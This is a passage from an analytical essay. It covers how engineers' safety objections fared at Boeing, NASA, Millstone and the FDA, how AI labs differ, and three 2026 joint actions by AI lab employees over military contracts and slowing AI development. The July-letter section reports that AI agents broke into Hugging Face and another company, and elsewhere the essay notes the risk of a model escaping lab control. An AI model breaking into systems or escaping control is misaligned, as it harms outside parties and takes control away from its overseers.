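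The disagreement is partly about which repair people mean. An order requiring repairs to the door might have failed because of the false record. Enough vents in the floor, if actually installed, could have kept the controls working even after the door came off, as Applegate's memo implied.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed everyone on board both planes. In each crash, a faulty sensor made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very weak oversight by the FAA. According to AirInsight's summary of the findings (2020), Boeing either dismissed or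 did not properly address concerns its employees had raised about MCAS.

In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. MCAS was vulnerable, and Boeing kept that design. The engineer had put the right question to people who could have changed the software, but had not refused to approve the design, so colleagues could answer the question without treating it as an objection.

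Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, objected more forcefully. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended shutting down the production line. Boeing kept it running, and Pierson retired that summer. The first crash came a few months later, but investigators traced both crashes mainly to MCAS, so pausing production to fix problems in the factory might not have prevented either.

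The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from the company. Both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Compliance would also have made it harder for an engineer inside Boeing to object, because her objection would have had to rest on her own judgement.

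### Millstone and the three General Electric engineers

Some engineers who could not persuade their employers still changed how regulators treated an industry. George Galatis worked for Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1992 he noticed that the company routinely moved all the fuel into a storage pool at once when refuelling the first of the plant's three reactors, although its safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only about a third. It also began moving the fuel sooner after shutdown than it was supposed to, when the fuel was hotter.

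Galatis argued with his managers for years before petitioning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1995. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's own staff had known about the practice and had not stopped it. After *Time* put Galatis on its cover in March 1996, the NRC examined Millstone much more closely and found many other problems. By that spring all three reactors were shut. One never restarted, and the others stayed closed until 1998 and 1999. The NRC also required plants nationwide to show that they were operating within their approved designs.

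Galatis changed regulation, but nobody has shown that he prevented an accident. Other plants also moved all their fuel at once, and the NRC approved the practice at Millstone once the company had analysed it properly. His strongest argument was that the plant's conduct did not match what its operator had told the regulator, which he could prove from documents without predicting a disaster.

Three General Electric engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from the company's nuclear division in February 1976 and told Congress that nuclear power was too dangerous. Bridenbaugh had been reviewing the Mark I, a type of containment building meant to hold in radioactive steam after an accident. He feared that some of these buildings could not withstand the forces of a serious pipe break, and he thought the plants should shut down while engineers checked them.

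The plants kept running, but over the following years their owners strengthened the containments under an NRC programme. The NRC had begun asking owners about the problem in 1975, before the resignations, though the publicity may have made the work faster or more thorough. The engineers also supported a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. Voters rejected it in June 1976, but the state legislature passed milder restrictions.

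In 2011, three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami cut off the power needed for cooling. The accident showed that these containments were vulnerable, and many people said the engineers had been right. But Bridenbaugh's main concern in 1976 had been the force of steam rushing into the containment after a pipe broke, and no accident of that kind has tested whether the strengthening was necessary.

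### Objections that worked

The clearest proof that an objection prevented a failure comes from an uncrewed mission, the European Space Agency's Huygens probe to Saturn's moon Titan. While the probe was on its way, Boris Smeds, an engineer at the agency, wanted a more realistic test of its radio link with its mother ship, Cassini. Others considered the test unnecessary, but he persisted. In February 2000 it showed that Cassini's receiver could not cope with the change in radio frequency caused by the two craft moving relative to each other, a flaw that would have lost much of the probe's data.

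The receiver was already in space, so the agencies changed Cassini's route to reduce the effect, and Huygens sent back its data in January 2005. Smeds succeeded where Rocha failed partly because he got his test, which reproduced the fault, so he no longer had to persuade people with his judgement alone. He also had nearly five years before the landing, whereas Rocha had days.

Engineers' objections also delayed a crewed NASA launch in 2009. A piece had broken off a hydrogen valve during a shuttle flight the previous November, and engineers worried that a larger fragment could rupture a pipe. NASA had planned to launch Discovery in February, but at a review on 20 February engineers said they could not yet show that the valves were safe, and managers postponed the flight. Discovery flew safely in March, after NASA had run more tests and begun using a better way to find cracks.

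This was almost the reverse of the Challenger teleconference, because the engineers' uncertainty counted as a reason to wait. But no one can show that a February launch would have ended badly. The engineers' objection could be like one of the 80 in the invented example that prevented a disaster, or like one of the 450 that only caused delay.

Medicine offers better evidence of lives saved, because outcomes can be compared between countries where a drug was sold and countries where it wasn't. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, despite repeated pressure from the company. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug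 to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where some doctors had received trial supplies.

When Kelsey first objected to the drug, she was worried about nerve damage, among other things, and did not know about the birth defects. She could still block it because the company could not sell it until it had satisfied her agency. Boisjoly had better evidence about the O-rings in the cold than Kelsey had about birth defects, but he had to persuade people to stop a launch that was already going ahead. Kelsey was also a government reviewer with no stake in the drug, so her success is better evidence for giving someone outside the company a veto than for the power of a company's own staff.

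### Procedures for dissent

Many organisations have tried to make objections effective without relying on one person's courage. The simplest approach is stop authority, a worker's formal right to halt a job on safety grounds. It is common in the oil industry, and everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it. On 20 April 2010 the crew got puzzling results from a pressure test of the well, accepted an explanation for them and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people. The right to stop work was of little use because the crew had convinced themselves that the well was safe.

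An organization can also claim to give employees a right that hardly exists in practice. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this did not reflect reality. Rocha had serious concerns and did not even feel able to send an email.

Airlines took a different approach after several crashes in which junior crew noticed a problem but did not press the captain about it. In 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew had mentioned the fuel. Crew resource management, which United introduced in 1981, trains junior crew to state a concern clearly and repeat it if necessary, and trains captains to invite such warnings.

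Studies generally find that this training improves attitudes and behaviour in simulators. Its effect on accidents is harder to isolate because aircraft, navigation and warning systems improved over the same period. Some of the best figures come from surgery. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that the annual surgical death rate fell by 18% at 74 US veterans' hospitals after they gave surgical teams similar training, compared with 7% at 34 hospitals that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

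Training does not always overcome deference. In December 1999, the captain of a Korean Air cargo jet banked too far after taking off from London Stansted because his instrument was faulty. The flight engineer called out warnings, but the first officer, whose own instrument was working, said nothing and did not take over. The plane crashed, killing all four people on board.

Confidential reporting helps with less urgent problems. Since 1976 NASA has run a system for the FAA in which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards. NASA removes their names, and someone who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has collected more than two million reports and sends alerts about hazards. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is, and the system gives nobody the power to stop a flight. But it preserves a record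 of near misses, which most industries lack.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets its staff file a formal differing professional opinion, which a panel reviews and a senior official must answer in writing. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one about new information on a nearby earthquake fault. He argued that the plant should shut until its owner proved that the plant met the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal. The procedure forced managers to give reasons that others could examine, but the plant kept running while they considered his objection. There has been no large earthquake at the plant to show who was right.

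NASA went further after Columbia by giving engineers and safety staff a line of authority separate from the managers responsible for schedules and budgets, so they could refuse to endorse a launch without those managers' permission. BTW Media notes that an independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations set for flying again, and that a large piece of foam still came off during the first flight, in July 2005.

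Before the next flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support a launch because of the remaining risk from foam. O'Connor had been the headquarters safety official when Columbia was damaged, and had taken no action on the request for pictures. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled both men, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

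The flight went well, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as earlier safe flights hadn't proved the O-rings safe. The new system could not guarantee that an objection would win. But unlike on the night before Challenger's launch, the person with final responsibility heard the objection directly, overruled it openly and had a plan in case he was wrong.

### How AI labs differ

Engineers in these industries usually had an agreed standard to appeal to, even when it was a poor one. Boisjoly could point to 53 degrees, and Galatis to the plant's safety analysis. AI labs have few such standards. Anthropic has often been unable to say whether a model had crossed one of its own thresholds, so an employee who thinks it has may find it even harder than Boisjoly did to quantify her concern. She may also have no earlier failures to compare it with, because the model's abilities are new.

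Outside regulators matter just as much. The NRC could keep Millstone shut, and the Food and Drug Administration could keep thalidomide off the market. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a lab does not need the state's approval before releasing a model. A lab can give an internal board the power to approve releases, as OpenAI did, but others may bypass it, as Microsoft did with its early test of GPT-4 in India.

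In some fields, such as the design of bridges and public buildings, a licensed engineer must approve the plans and can lose the licence for approving unsafe ones. This gives the engineer a strong reason to refuse, and the employer can't ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead. AI researchers have no such licence, and neither do many engineers at American aerospace companies, because most states exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing.

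The DC-10 is a closer comparison to AI labs than the space shuttle is, because McDonnell Douglas had commercial competitors, while NASA had no rival ready to launch its crew. The FAA describes three manufacturers competing in a market that many people thought could not support all three, which gave McDonnell Douglas a reason to avoid bad publicity about the plane's cargo door. A lab manager who hears an objection shortly before a release is under similar pressure.

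Objections could be more useful at AI labs than in the shuttle program, because a lab that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, while nobody can call back a shuttle a minute after launch. An engineer who loses the argument before a release may still win it afterwards, when there is more evidence. That doesn't help if the lab has published the model's weights, if someone has stolen them, or if the danger is that the model will escape the lab's control.

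## Joint letters by employees of rival labs

If employees persuade an AI lab to keep a costly safety pledge, a rival may do the work instead, as Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft did after Google dropped Project Maven. NASA's engineers did not face this problem. Employees of competing labs tried to act together three times in 2026, with a letter on military AI in February, a court brief in March, and a letter on slowing AI development in July. Only the February letter asked their employers to refuse anything, and OpenAI and Google both later signed Pentagon contracts that allowed any lawful use.

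### When acting together can help

Suppose the Pentagon asks two labs to drop the same limit on military use, and give each outcome an invented score. If both refuse, the limit survives and each lab gets 3 points. If only one accepts, it wins the contract and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both accept, each gets 1. Each lab does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and get 1 point instead of 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that its rival will refuse doesn't give a lab a reason to refuse too, because it would still get 4 points by accepting and only 3 by refusing.

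Staff can change the scores. If employees would leave a lab that accepted alone and join the one that refused, accepting alone might be worth only 2 points. Each lab would then prefer to refuse if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to refuse, so evidence about the rival's intentions can change what a lab does.

A joint letter can therefore help by warning each lab that it will lose staff if it accepts, and by reassuring it that the other lab will refuse too.

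### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February letter mainly offered reassurance. Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy.

According to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* (2026), the signers accused the Pentagon of threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make Google and OpenAI each fear the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They urged the leaders of both companies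 to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter by the evening of 26 February. The total soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It was close to 900 by 10 March. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, verified that signers worked at the two companies but let them stay anonymous. About half of the signers were anonymous at first, which suggests that many thought it risky to oppose a contract their employer was negotiating.

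But the signers did not threaten to resign or stop work, so the letter gave managers little reason to expect to lose staff if they accepted. It also showed each company what some of the other's employees wanted, but not what the other's executives would do, which was what mattered. xAI had already agreed that week to supply the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would have had at least one supplier even if both companies had refused.

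### What OpenAI and Google signed

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day, within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The February signers wanted a refusal that did not depend on the Pentagon's own rules. OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards cover what the contract's wording does not. Its models run only in the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons, and its own staff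 with security clearances stay involved. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to current law and policy even if these change later.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced stricter surveillance terms that bar deliberate monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This closes an important gap, because the government can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, according to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The National Security Agency would also need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

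The Intercept (2026) reports that the changes followed widespread criticism of the original wording. Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The backlash included both staff dissent and customer boycotts of ChatGPT, and nothing shows how much the letter contributed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

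Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed its classified deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April. Google employees published their letter against such work the same day. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

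OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon offered them to Google, but it is hard to blame OpenAI alone for Google's weaker terms.

Each agreement still made the next one easier to defend. Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. In the invented example, once one lab has accepted, a joint refusal is no longer possible, and the other lab gets 0 points for refusing and 1 for accepting. The signers had identified this danger correctly, but OpenAI agreed about a day after they went public.

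### The court brief for Anthropic

The second joint action was about what happens to a lab that refuses alone. On 9 March, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The signatories, who included Jeff Dean, filed as amici curiae (outsiders who offer a court their views) and said they were acting in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, quotes their warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI and beyond.

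The signers asked nothing of their own employers, and the OpenAI signers' position was consistent with their company's, which had publicly opposed the label. But if courts stopped the government from punishing a lab for keeping its limits, any lab would have less to lose by refusing. In the example with staff pressure, raising a lab's score for refusing alone from 0 to above 1 would make refusing the better choice whatever its rival did.

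On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, finding that it was likely to succeed in its claims that the government had retaliated against its speech and denied it due process, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The employees' brief was one of several. PPC Land reports that one from retired military officers carried particular weight because it challenged the government's claim that an injunction would disrupt military operations. The employees had no comparable expertise, and there is no sign that their brief changed the result.

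The government appealed, and in September Anthropic lost a related case in Washington, where a divided appeals panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case. For now, a lab considering refusing on its own has to expect that the government may punish it and that the courts may allow it.

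### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter was about a larger version of the same problem, in which no lab wants to slow down while its rivals speed up. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signers warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

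They did not ask any lab to slow down. The tools would let governments and companies slow AI development later, and might include ways to verify that every lab was complying.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that Ilya Sutskever was among the signers. Other prominent names included:

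- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann
- OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki
- Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao
- Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines

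Thezvi also relays a first-day count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, because LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the headcount reported in March. Using the March headcount, nearly 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed. Even at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, only about one in ten employees had signed on the first day, compared with 97% for OpenAI's 2023 letter. This suggests that managers weren't pressing everyone to sign.

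### Was the July letter staff pressure?

The letter hardly counts as employee voice at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies backed it. Anthropic announced its support and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said it hoped to help the government and other labs develop the tools. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Nobody has said publicly what OpenAI changed, but a company that helps write its employees' letter has a chance to keep out demands it doesn't want to meet.

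The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and some signers used the comments on its website to criticise their employers, so it wasn't simply a corporate statement. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied these comments on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. In one, Google employee Swante Scholz worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. About 24% of the signers were anonymous, roughly half the share in February, so fear of the consequences seems to have fallen but not disappeared.

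Several signers hoped to make a private belief public. Schulman wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. An engineer at Google may privately want a slowdown and assume that her counterparts at OpenAI don't, while they assume the same about her. Once hundreds of people at each lab have signed, neither side can easily keep assuming this.

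Politicians can also cite the letter. On 4 August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed it and called for mandatory AI rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). He mentioned its 1,300 signers and the recent break-ins by AI models. Calling for rules on an industry is easier when its own chief scientists have warned that its progress could outrun human control. But a statement of support is far from a law, and the break-ins had given him another good reason to speak.

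The signatories also agreed on less than the list of names might suggest. They shared only the belief that the option to slow down should exist. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good.

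Thezvi thinks this was the right compromise, because stronger wording would have lost important signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by saying it could improve people's commutes.

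A less flattering reading is that the labs passed responsibility to the government while carrying on as before. No signer promised to refuse work, and no company accepted a limit. OpenAI had already pledged that if a model reached the "critical" level in its own safety policy, it would pause development until it had better controls. Several outside experts thought the July break-ins might have reached that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI did not confirm whether they had, though it shut down the prototype involved, and Altman said the company had paused its own model training. The letter's signers could have asked OpenAI to say publicly whether its pledge applied, but they asked for new tools instead.

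The labs had good reasons to involve the government. Shared beliefs are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and someone has to penalize defection. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree among themselves, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted in her comment. But Schulman wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, and the request to the federal government didn't oblige them to. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. Both that letter and the July letter use the phrase "pace the frontier", but this doesn't show that the employees prompted the lawmakers to write.

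### Requests, risks and results

| | February letter | March court brief | July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked of employers | Refuse the Pentagon's demands together | Nothing | Nothing directly |
| Signers | Nearly 900 by 10 March | 37 | 1,324 by 2 August |
| Main risk to signers | Opposing a contract their employer was negotiating | Publicly opposing the government, a major customer | Small where the employer had endorsed the letter |
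| What happened next | OpenAI and Google signed; OpenAI then tightened its terms | Anthropic won an injunction but lost a related case | Anthropic, OpenAI and a congressman endorsed it |

No employer appears to have punished anyone for signing any of the three letters. Jasmine Wang signed the July letter and OpenAI dismissed her in October, but neither she nor the company has linked her dismissal to the letter. Jacob Coxon also signed it, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

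None of the three actions included a promise to do anything if the request failed. Employees of several labs could have made one by extending the proposed resignation pact across companies, with each signer promising to leave if their own lab was the first to accept the Pentagon's terms. The first lab to accept would then have risked losing staff. But the people who left would have needed another employer, and by May Anthropic was the only leading lab still refusing those terms.
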